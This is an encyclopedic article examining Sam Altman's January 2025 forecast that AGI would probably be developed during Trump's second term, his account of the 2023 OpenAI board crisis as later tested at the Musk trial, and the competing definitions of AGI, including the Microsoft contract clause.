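# Sam Altman's January 2025 prediction that AGI would probably be developed during Trump's second term

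## What Altman predicted and how it was received

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. On 5 January 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek published an interview in which he told the journalist Josh Tyrangiel that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably come during the presidential term Donald Trump was about to begin. AGI means, loosely, AI with the breadth of human ability, as opposed to a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to build it. In its Charter, which the AI evaluation group METR dates to 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions are in use, some much easier to satisfy, but OpenAI's own is the natural first standard for its chief executive's forecast.

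At the time, ChatGPT had been public for a little over two years, and Trump's inauguration was two weeks away. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*, OpenAI's public relations team had suggested the interview as a chance for Altman to look back over those two years and "clarify a few things". Part of it covered November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him and he returned within days. Altman studied computer science as an undergraduate and has spent most of his career funding and growing startups, including as president of the accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. He is not an AI researcher, but his forecasts are informed by unreleased work inside a leading laboratory. He also has an obvious stake in how outsiders see that work.

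### The wording

Altman made the prediction while explaining why he had given $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund. He said AI had reached a point that must "transcend any political issues". Hetzner (2025), in *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won't abuse his political power*, reported that he then said, "I think AGI will probably get developed during this president's term," and added that "getting that right seems really important".

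Altman said AGI would "probably" be developed during Trump's second term, but he didn't give a probability. In ordinary use, "probably" means better than even odds, which could be 55% or 90%. Someone who means 55% expects to be wrong almost half the time. If AGI hasn't been developed by January 2029, that will count against Altman, but how heavily depends on the probability he had in mind.

Altman predicted that AGI would probably be "developed" during Trump's term, which doesn't require its release. A company could finish a system and spend months testing it, or keep it for its own use, and the prediction would come true before anyone outside could check. Altman also named no developer, so a model from Google, Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory would count as much as one from OpenAI. Who gets there first is supposed to matter to OpenAI, which promises in its Charter to stop competing with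 a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, and to start helping, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman's prediction that someone would probably develop AGI within four years falls well short of that condition.

The deadline is the only firm part of the prediction. Joe Biden was still president on the day of publication, but the discussion of the donation makes it clear that Altman meant Trump, whose second term runs from 20 January 2025 to 20 January 2029.

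AGI is the least precise term in the prediction, which leaves Altman a lot of freedom to judge whether his forecast came true. He called it "a very sloppy term", a remark that TIME printed right beside the prediction. In 2024 OpenAI had drawn up a scale of five levels of AI progress (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations), and PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, a news report on the interview, quoted him as saying that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". He hoped the levels would give people something more specific to argue about than whether a system is or isn't AGI. He also offered a rough test, quoted in *Altman* (Keegan, 2025), a short piece for the financial news site Sherwood. If a company could hire an AI as a remote employee and get a great software engineer, he said, many people would call that "AGI-ish". This is a much lower bar than the Charter's, which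 requires AI to do most valuable work rather than a single occupation.

When Tyrangiel asked about the new administration's role in AI, Altman said the most useful thing would be infrastructure built in the United States, "and lots of it". He agreed with Trump that it had become "wild" how hard it was to build power plants and data centers there, and he blamed accumulated bureaucracy. The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, also reported his view that the United States must lead in AI. Altman played down the donation, saying that he supports any president, though Keegan noted that he had given nothing to Biden's inauguration.

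### *Reflections* and the forecasts of 2024

On the same day, Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that he and his colleagues were now confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce. He added that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. Altman ended the post by thanking Tyrangiel "for sort of prompting this".

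*Reflections* gives no date for AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) noticed. The closest Altman came was to say that everyone would see what OpenAI sees "in the next few years". The blog post explains his confidence about the method, which helps to make sense of the timing he gave in the interview, and vice versa. If OpenAI already knows how to build AGI, much of what remains is getting enough money, chips and electricity, so it makes sense that Altman, who believes this, would talk to an incoming president about power plants.

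Altman had made similar predictions in 2024. He wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away; three thousand days is a little over eight years. Late in the year, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* reported, he told Reddit users that AGI was possible on existing hardware, and told the podcast 20VC that in five years people would be saying the AGI moment "came and went", with surprisingly little change to society. On 4 December, Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him on stage at the New York Times' annual DealBook Summit (*DealBook Summit*, 2024). In a remark TIME later quoted, Altman guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less", with superintelligence still a long way beyond it. McKay, in *OpenAI's Altman*, took him to mean that AGI would arrive within a few years.

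In November 2024, Robb had reported in *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us* that Altman expected AI to match human intelligence within a year. In the Bloomberg interview, Altman recalled having once named 2025 as the year OpenAI would build AGI, ten years after its founding, and called that date "totally random". Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson seized on the admission in *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025), which the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried.

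The interview changed Altman's earlier timeline very little. Five years from late 2024 is late 2029, some months after Trump leaves office, but if AGI has come and gone by then, it must have arrived earlier, quite possibly within the term. The interview did add a specific deadline, the end of Trump's term. Altman had said in December that AGI would matter less than people thought, but in January he said that getting it right was really important. The two remarks are compatible if the importance lies in what follows AGI, but he was plainly stressing different things to different audiences.

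### Headlines, doubters and rivals

News outlets dropped or strengthened Altman's "probably" on the first day of coverage. Sherwood ran Keegan's piece under the headline "Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time". In the English version of The Asia Business Daily's report, which the paper made with an AI translation service, "probably" became "highly likely".

PYMNTS went further, with a headline saying that OpenAI's new model "Passes AGI Threshold". The mistake came from the name of a benchmark, ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test whether a model can reason about problems unlike those it has trained on. Altman told Tyrangiel that the benchmark's organisers would count a score of 85% as a pass. OpenAI's o3, a model that uses extra computing power to work through a problem before it answers, had scored 87.5%. Altman described the benchmark as "a North Star toward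 AGI", and in the same interview he put AGI itself in the future.

Altman was partly to blame for the confusion over whether OpenAI had already reached AGI. Fortune had already put the question "Is this AGI?" in a headline when OpenAI unveiled o3 on 20 December (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*). On 4 January Altman posted a six-word story on X about being near the singularity, the supposed point at which AI transforms civilisation, without knowing which side of it he was on. Fast Company Middle East then read *Reflections* as a hint that OpenAI either had AGI or was clearly aiming for it. By 20 January, the day Trump took office, rumours that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI were spreading so fast that Altman told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

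Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, was among those who understood Altman correctly but disagreed. He replied the next day in *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*. The title slightly overstates Altman's claim, which was that he knew how to build AGI. Marcus argued that several old problems still had no principled solution. The main one was distribution shift, in which models that do well on questions resembling their training data become unreliable when the questions change. He cited a paper in which o1, the predecessor of o3, did 30% worse on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, after changes as slight as new variable names. He also pointed to models' weak common sense and tendency to invent facts, and complained that OpenAI had published no clean test of how o3 handles unfamiliar material. But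 he said he was not absolutely certain that AGI was out of sight. His evidence about the models of 2024 was good, and it bore directly on Altman's claim in *Reflections* to know how to build AGI. It bore less directly on the forecast, which gave the field four more years to find fixes.

TIME also quoted Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, who described categorical declarations as "sort of ungrounded to me and over the top". Suleyman was speaking about whether AGI is possible on today's hardware, as Altman had claimed on Reddit, and he gave robotics as one reason for doubt. His objection to overconfidence applies less to Altman's prediction than to most, because Altman said only that AGI would "probably" be developed within four years.

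Two of Altman's rivals had suggested earlier dates. Musk, who by then ran xAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had both said that AI systems could outsmart humans by 2026.

In *OpenAI #10*, a long blog commentary on the interview and *Reflections*, Zvi Mowshowitz took Altman at his word about where OpenAI was heading. He objected to how little Altman had said about the danger, not to the date. When Tyrangiel asked about risk, Altman said he expected serious short-term trouble in cybersecurity and biology, found the long-term risks hard to picture precisely, and believed the only way to deal with any of it was to "ship product and learn". Mowshowitz thought gradual release had probably helped safety so far, but he did not believe that reacting to faults in present systems would be enough to make a superintelligent one safe.

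### What researchers expected

Alongside these opinions, TIME cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who together gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans on most tasks by 2027. The figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, but TIME was wrong to write "most". The question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to leave aside work that inherently requires a human, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. "Every task" is a much stricter standard than the Charter's "most economically valuable work", so the respondents would presumably have given a higher probability for AGI as the Charter defines it.

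Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) took part between 5 and 24 October 2023, and 1,714 answered this question. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which produced a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives roughly 14% by January 2029. Altman's "probably" means more than 50%, which is far above that estimate even with some allowance for the harder definition.

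However, the survey is an unreliable benchmark. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and they put even odds 17 years away. The other half estimated its chance by years the survey team had chosen, and they put even odds 34 years away. A separate group answered a question about the automation of all occupations, which should be nearly the same as all tasks, and put even odds at 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not expert forecasters and that such large framing effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of any single answer.

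The survey TIME quoted in January 2025 dated from October 2023, fifteen months before the interview and before OpenAI had released o1 or announced o3. Opinion was changing quickly, and the year by which respondents gave even odds of AI performing all tasks had moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one.

### The question of interest

Altman had a financial interest in predicting that AGI was close. TIME reported that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, had projected annual losses of $14 billion by 2026, and did not expect a profit before 2029. It therefore needed investors who believed AGI would arrive soon.

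Olson argued that even Altman's candour worked as salesmanship, because admitting that an earlier date had been random made his next one sound more credible, though it was just as speculative. She also saw a political use for the prediction. If AGI is only a few years away, ordinary regulation looks too slow to bother with, and if the world then carries on much as before, as Altman had said at DealBook, regulation also looks unnecessary. Both conclusions would suit a president already inclined to regulate lightly.

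This is a good reason not to accept the date on Altman's word, but it does not show that the date is wrong or that he was insincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at the University of Cambridge, suggested another explanation in an AFP report by Barfield (2025): people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them. If so, a laboratory chief could sincerely hold an unrepresentative view. Commercial interest can also favour later dates. Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, stood to lose access to OpenAI's models once AGI arrived, so it had a reason to hope AGI was far off.

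Agreement from people with nothing to sell is a better test, and at least one well-placed person did agree. Ben Buchanan, who had been the top adviser on AI in the Biden White House, thought AGI was likely during Trump's second term, according to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*. When Buchanan appeared on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* in March 2025, Klein said he had invited him partly because he was "not connected to an A.I. lab". Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* described Buchanan's view more loosely, as transformative AI before the end of the decade, which could mean nearly two years after Altman's deadline. Buchanan drew no salary from a lab, but anyone making AI policy in Washington in those years heard a great deal from the companies, so his estimate may have partly come from them.

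Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are further from the industry. Grace and colleagues note that their median date fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, which is about two years after Trump's term ends and sixteen years before the researchers' date of 2047. Altman's date was early by the standards of people with no stake in OpenAI, but no longer eccentric.

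## Altman's account of the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for, in effect, deceiving them. He told Tyrangiel that they deceived him during the weekend that followed. Much more evidence has come out since the interview, mostly because Elon Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, for abandoning the company's charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, jurors heard testimony from most of the people involved.

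### How a nonprofit board could dismiss him

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money, capped what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in control, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The mission was supposed to come before investors' returns. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion but got no vote on who ran the company.

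David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission. He said that choosing and judging the chief executive is among their most important jobs, and that they can properly dismiss him if they conclude he isn't advancing the mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, but Altman also accepts that the board had the legal power to fire him.

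In November 2023 the board had four members besides Altman and Brockman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 16 November these four signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day they announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

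### Friday and Saturday

In *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the board fired him without warning on a video call while he was in a Las Vegas hotel room, and published its announcement right after hanging up. He wrote that nobody could get a satisfactory answer about what had happened or why. He gave more detail under oath in May 2026, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He testified that the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. He said he warned them that announcing the firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop.

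The former directors agree that they kept the decision secret. Toner has said that they told only their lawyers, because they knew Altman would try to undermine them if he found out (Quartz, 2024). Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman by disappearing email. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would make their discussions "disappear".

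It is harder to know how puzzled Altman really was. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Altman understood what had happened much better than he admitted. Murati had apparently given him a written list of complaints in September 2022, but they were about constant panic, shifting priorities and hearing about his concerns from other people. He could have read the list without expecting the board to call him dishonest.

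Altman said that two directors phoned on Saturday morning to discuss his return. He was "supermad" and refused, then agreed on condition that the whole board quit. He told Tyrangiel that he wished he had "taken a different tack", although the demand had felt fair at the time. At the trial he confirmed that he had set this condition. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported the day after his testimony that he had wanted a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me".

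Altman doesn't mention another conversation from that weekend. Sutskever testified that, on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the board about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about it but, speaking from memory two years later, said the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. A call with Anthropic's leaders followed, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. Drew, reporting on the deposition for The Information, noted that the deal could have put Anthropic's Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. If Sutskever remembered correctly, the directors were considering a future without Altman at about the time Altman believed they were arranging his return.

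### Sunday and the appointment of Emmett Shear

Altman's most serious accusation is that the directors engaged in "real deception" about his return. He told Tyrangiel that they spent the weekend assuring him that a deal was almost done and that they were only waiting for legal advice while lawyers drafted the paperwork. When he asked whether they were telling him the truth, they answered, "You're coming back." On Sunday night they announced that Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, was the new chief executive.

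Mowshowitz rejects the accusation. He points out that Altman had given the board a series of public deadlines, with the clear message that missing them would destroy OpenAI. The directors couldn't meet his terms in time, so they appointed a temporary chief executive who was willing to help bring him back and who stepped aside within days. Mowshowitz thinks the directors still intended to reinstate Altman.

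The best evidence is 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which came out at the trial. When Murati wrote that the directors were convinced he had to go, Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He was writing privately to an ally, more than a year before the Bloomberg interview, so he probably did believe that the board had promised to reinstate him, but his word is still the only evidence that it made the promise.

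The same texts undermine his claim that the deal was nearly done. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", but that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". The two sides were evidently still arguing over terms, and Altman was rejecting some of them.

But the record also casts doubt on Mowshowitz's account. In a statement that Sunday, the board said it "firmly stands by its decision" as the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Murati texted Altman that the directors had explained to her all their reasons "why you can't be ceo". Both messages make it hard to believe that the board still meant to bring Altman back.

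The directors also had a practical reason to replace Murati quickly. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, they brought in Shear while she was working to bring Altman back. By her own account in the texts, she had already rehired him, and D'Angelo knew. Most likely, negotiations failed and the directors turned to someone who wouldn't reverse their decision. Some of them may have been more encouraging on the phone than the whole board was prepared to be, and Altman could sincerely have felt deceived.

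### The staff revolt and his return

Altman said that on Monday "all these people threaten to quit" and the board decided to reverse course. Field reports that more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. OpenAI had about 770 employees in total, according to 凤凰网科技, and Nadella had offered to hire all of them. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports his testimony that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement and only wanted to stabilise OpenAI. That may be true, but he had also helped Altman turn down D'Angelo's proposal.

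In his short version, Altman sounds like a bystander to the employee revolt. But he texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, so he knew about the letter beforehand and took some part in deciding when to send it. McCauley testified that she had heard second-hand that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

Murati was the first to sign, although her complaints had helped bring about the dismissal. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind".

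Sutskever signed too. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, and that he testified he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. So his signature doesn't mean he had come to think his accusations were false.

The directors were also under pressure. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. He had demanded that all the directors leave, but only Toner, McCauley and Sutskever did, and D'Angelo stayed.

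### What he concedes and what he denies

When Tyrangiel asked what the board had meant by "consistently candid", Altman said he had objected to what he saw as conflicts of interest and other problem behaviour by "various board members", and that they "were not happy" with how he had tried to remove them. He conceded, "Lesson learned on that." But he denied doing anything "sneaky", saying only that he had been moving very fast and "the board did not understand the full picture".

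Altman's attempts to remove directors are central to the dispute. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever, who later opposed Altman, shared his complaint about Toner. He testified that he thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, that he discussed her departure with Altman, and that he supported it at one point. Both sides agree that Altman tried to remove her. The claim that he lied to do so rests largely on the word of the former directors. Mowshowitz thinks it likely that he lied, but relies on their side's reports.

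Toner's and Altman's accounts of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 conflict less than they seem to. Toner says the board got no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman told Tyrangiel that he had "a different memory and interpretation", but he admitted that he hadn't told the directors it would be "a huge deal". His failure to predict ChatGPT's success is easy to excuse, since almost nobody expected it. Not mentioning the launch at all would be harder to excuse, and his answer leaves unclear whether he did.

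Murati's testimony is more damaging because it is a specific allegation, made under oath by the executive Altman was talking to. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal board that checked the safety of models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she replied "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

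Sutskever's memo included the same episode, but he provides little independent support for it. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In his deposition, he said that most or all of the screenshots in it had come from Murati. He had not spoken to the lawyer in the GPT-4 Turbo story, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He had also repeated a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Murati had heard from a colleague. He never checked that claim, and he said the experience had taught him that firsthand knowledge was critically important.

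He didn't withdraw the charge, though, and part of it came from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, but he also called the board inexperienced and the process rushed.

Toner and McCauley described a broader problem. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. McCauley told the court that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as four witnesses against Altman's honesty. They count for somewhat less than four independent witnesses, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, and Toner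 said that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Even so, Altman's "full picture" explanation doesn't fit Murati's evidence, because she described a false statement, which is worse than a hurried briefing.

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". He wouldn't concede that the board had fired him for lying, and the jury didn't decide the question. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had filed his suit too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

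### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board had already commissioned an investigation from the law firm WilmerHale. It was overseen by Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, and the economist Larry Summers, who had both joined as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

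Toner and McCauley renewed their criticism in The Economist that May. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the claims. They cited WilmerHale's findings and said they had found Altman forthcoming.

Toner's sworn account fits the finding about trust quite well, since she described a board that had stopped believing its chief executive. Without the underlying evidence, however, outsiders can't tell from the published summary whether trust broke down because Altman lied or because of an honest misunderstanding. Altman echoed the review's language in court, describing "a breakdown of trust between me and the board". Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but couldn't judge the investigation itself. Mowshowitz dismisses the review as something Altman "swept" under the rug.

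### The old board's fear of AGI

Although he was angry, Altman told Tyrangiel that he respected the former directors. He thought they had acted from "misplaced but genuine conviction" about the danger of AGI going wrong, and perhaps because they believed AGI was "right around the corner" and OpenAI was being irresponsible. According to Sutskever, when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Altman defended this remark, her most notorious, as "what courage of convictions actually looks like".

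Some evidence supports Altman's reading. Murati texted him that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi", and Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely. McCauley worried about weak oversight when, she said, "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". They expected AGI to matter enormously and did not trust Altman to lead its development, but none of them described a simple disagreement about how close AGI was. By praising their convictions about AGI, Altman recast an accusation about his honesty as a difference of opinion about technology, which is a more comfortable subject for him.

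Altman accepted a share of the blame. In *Reflections* he called the crisis "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and wrote that OpenAI had since built a stronger system. He had been blunter about the old system in a 2024 podcast interview, which Molo played to the jury. In it, he said the board could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. By the trial, Altman was chief executive of both the nonprofit foundation and the company it oversees. Molo asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. After some resistance, Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

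## What would count as AGI, and who decides

Judging Altman's prediction requires choosing a threshold for AGI. By January 2025, he and his company had supplied four: the definition in OpenAI's Charter, the remote software engineer he described to Tyrangiel, the five levels, and a profit figure in a contract with Microsoft. The same system can qualify as AGI under one of these thresholds but not another.

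A hypothetical system finished in 2028 does a software engineer's whole job remotely, as well as a great human engineer would. It turns a manager's vague request into a plan, writes and tests the code, asks colleagues when it gets stuck, and fixes whatever breaks later. But it can't do physical work, and it earns its developer far less than $100 billion.

### The Charter's definition

Under the Charter, AGI must be highly autonomous and outperform people, not just match them, at most economically valuable work. The definition measures ability and autonomy, and uses economic value only to determine which work counts. A system could therefore meet it without leaving the laboratory or affecting the economy.

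To find out whether a system qualifies, somebody would have to compare it with human workers in a wide range of occupations. Outside researchers could do this if the developer gave them access, but they would first have to decide whether "most" in the definition refers to jobs, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the definition includes "a value judgement", because what counts as valuable depends on such things as wages, regulation and "what societies choose to reward". If AI made software almost free, programming would shrink as a share of valuable work, and an AI system's programming ability would count less towards meeting the definition.

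The imaginary engineer doesn't meet the Charter's definition if it can only program, since programming is a single occupation. A system that capable could probably do a lot of other office work too, and then the answer might depend on whether physical work counts, which the Charter's definition doesn't rule out. But Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's public definition as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. The engineer comes much closer to meeting that version, which leaves out manual labour and only requires a system to match humans.

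### The remote employee

Altman's own example, an AI system that can do an engineer's job, is the easiest to check. An employer could hire the system, give it an engineer's work for several months and compare its results with those of the engineers on staff. If the developer kept the system to itself, only the developer could run the comparison. This test covers ability and autonomy within one occupation, but not profit.

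Altman was cautious about how much this would prove. Keegan quoted him as first listing questions to which he had no "deep, precise answers": whether the system should match the best people in a field or those at the 98th percentile, how autonomous it should be, and whether it could start as a computer program and "decide it wants to become a doctor". He then guessed what "a lot of people would say".

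The question about becoming a doctor matters most here because it is about whether a system can take up a profession it wasn't built for. That ability is close to what "general" means in artificial general intelligence, and an employer who hires an AI to write software never learns whether the AI has it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in its name.

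### The five levels

OpenAI shared its five-level scale with Bloomberg in July 2024. As The Enlightened Spectator describes the levels in *Artificial General Intelligence*, chatbots converse, reasoners solve problems at a human level, agents take actions, innovators help with invention, and organizations do the work of an organization. The scale mixes abilities, such as conversation, problem-solving and invention, with acting as an agent, which is mostly a matter of autonomy. The top level comes closest to measuring economic effect, though an AI could presumably run an organization that loses money.

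The imaginary engineer meets the first three of OpenAI's levels. It would reach the fourth only if it also helped to invent things, and it falls short of the fifth because it does one employee's job. Outsiders could check most of this on a released product, although they might disagree about what the levels mean, since each description is only a few words long. They still couldn't tell whether the engineer was AGI, because OpenAI didn't label any level as AGI.

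Altman remarked that some people would call each level AGI, and this was true even of the lowest level. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the time already qualified, because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. By that standard, AGI already existed when Altman made his prediction. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term before companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while reading far less. He would presumably refuse to call the engineer AGI if it had needed most of the internet to learn its job.

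### The $100 billion test

The fourth standard became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the key passage, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Information relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Neither company has published the agreement, and according to The Enlightened Spectator, neither has contradicted the report.

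Profit measures economic effect, but it is a poor guide to ability because it also depends on costs and competition. If three companies sold equally good AI engineers, they might cut prices until none of them made much money. The test also applies only to OpenAI, but Altman's prediction covers any developer.

If the test is profits OpenAI has already earned, accountants could check it. The imaginary engineer would fail, and so would almost anything else OpenAI could build before Trump leaves office. TIME reported that OpenAI thought even its annual revenue might not reach $100 billion until 2029. But the wording The Information reported refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, which nobody can audit. Somebody at OpenAI could have added up the salaries companies might save by using the engineer and concluded that the $100 billion would come in time.

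### Who could declare it

When Altman gave the interview, OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether the company had reached AGI. According to TIME, The Information had reported that the board could declare "sufficient AGI" at its "reasonable discretion", which would end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models. The word "reasonable" presumably gave Microsoft some grounds to contest a frivolous declaration. As The Enlightened Spectator points out, the power belonged to whichever directors were in office, so the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had it too.

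OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early, because it would then no longer have to share its most valuable models with Microsoft. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The power to declare AGI helped OpenAI in negotiations even when OpenAI didn't use it.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. Microsoft was its largest backer and exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI also needed new investors, who might have wondered what they would get if it built AGI. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine joked, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI would build its superintelligence, pay the investors their capped return and say "bye".

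On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI's board would no longer make the final decision (OpenAI, 2025). The companies didn't say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply.

They also reduced what depended on the answer. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. It would still lose some things if the panel verified AGI:

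- its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to host access to the models for developers
- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030
- its share of OpenAI's revenue

The revenue share was probably the strongest remaining incentive. A source told CNBC that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Quartz (2026). Verified AGI would eventually have saved OpenAI $20 on every $100 of sales. Microsoft, which now owned about 27% of OpenAI, would have recovered roughly $5 of that through its stake, but it still had good reason to want a late declaration.

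The panel's role lasted six months. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. They didn't publish the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included the $100 billion figure. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence stopped being exclusive immediately, whether or not anyone had built AGI.

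Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, telling reporters that AGI no longer triggered any contractual terms and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

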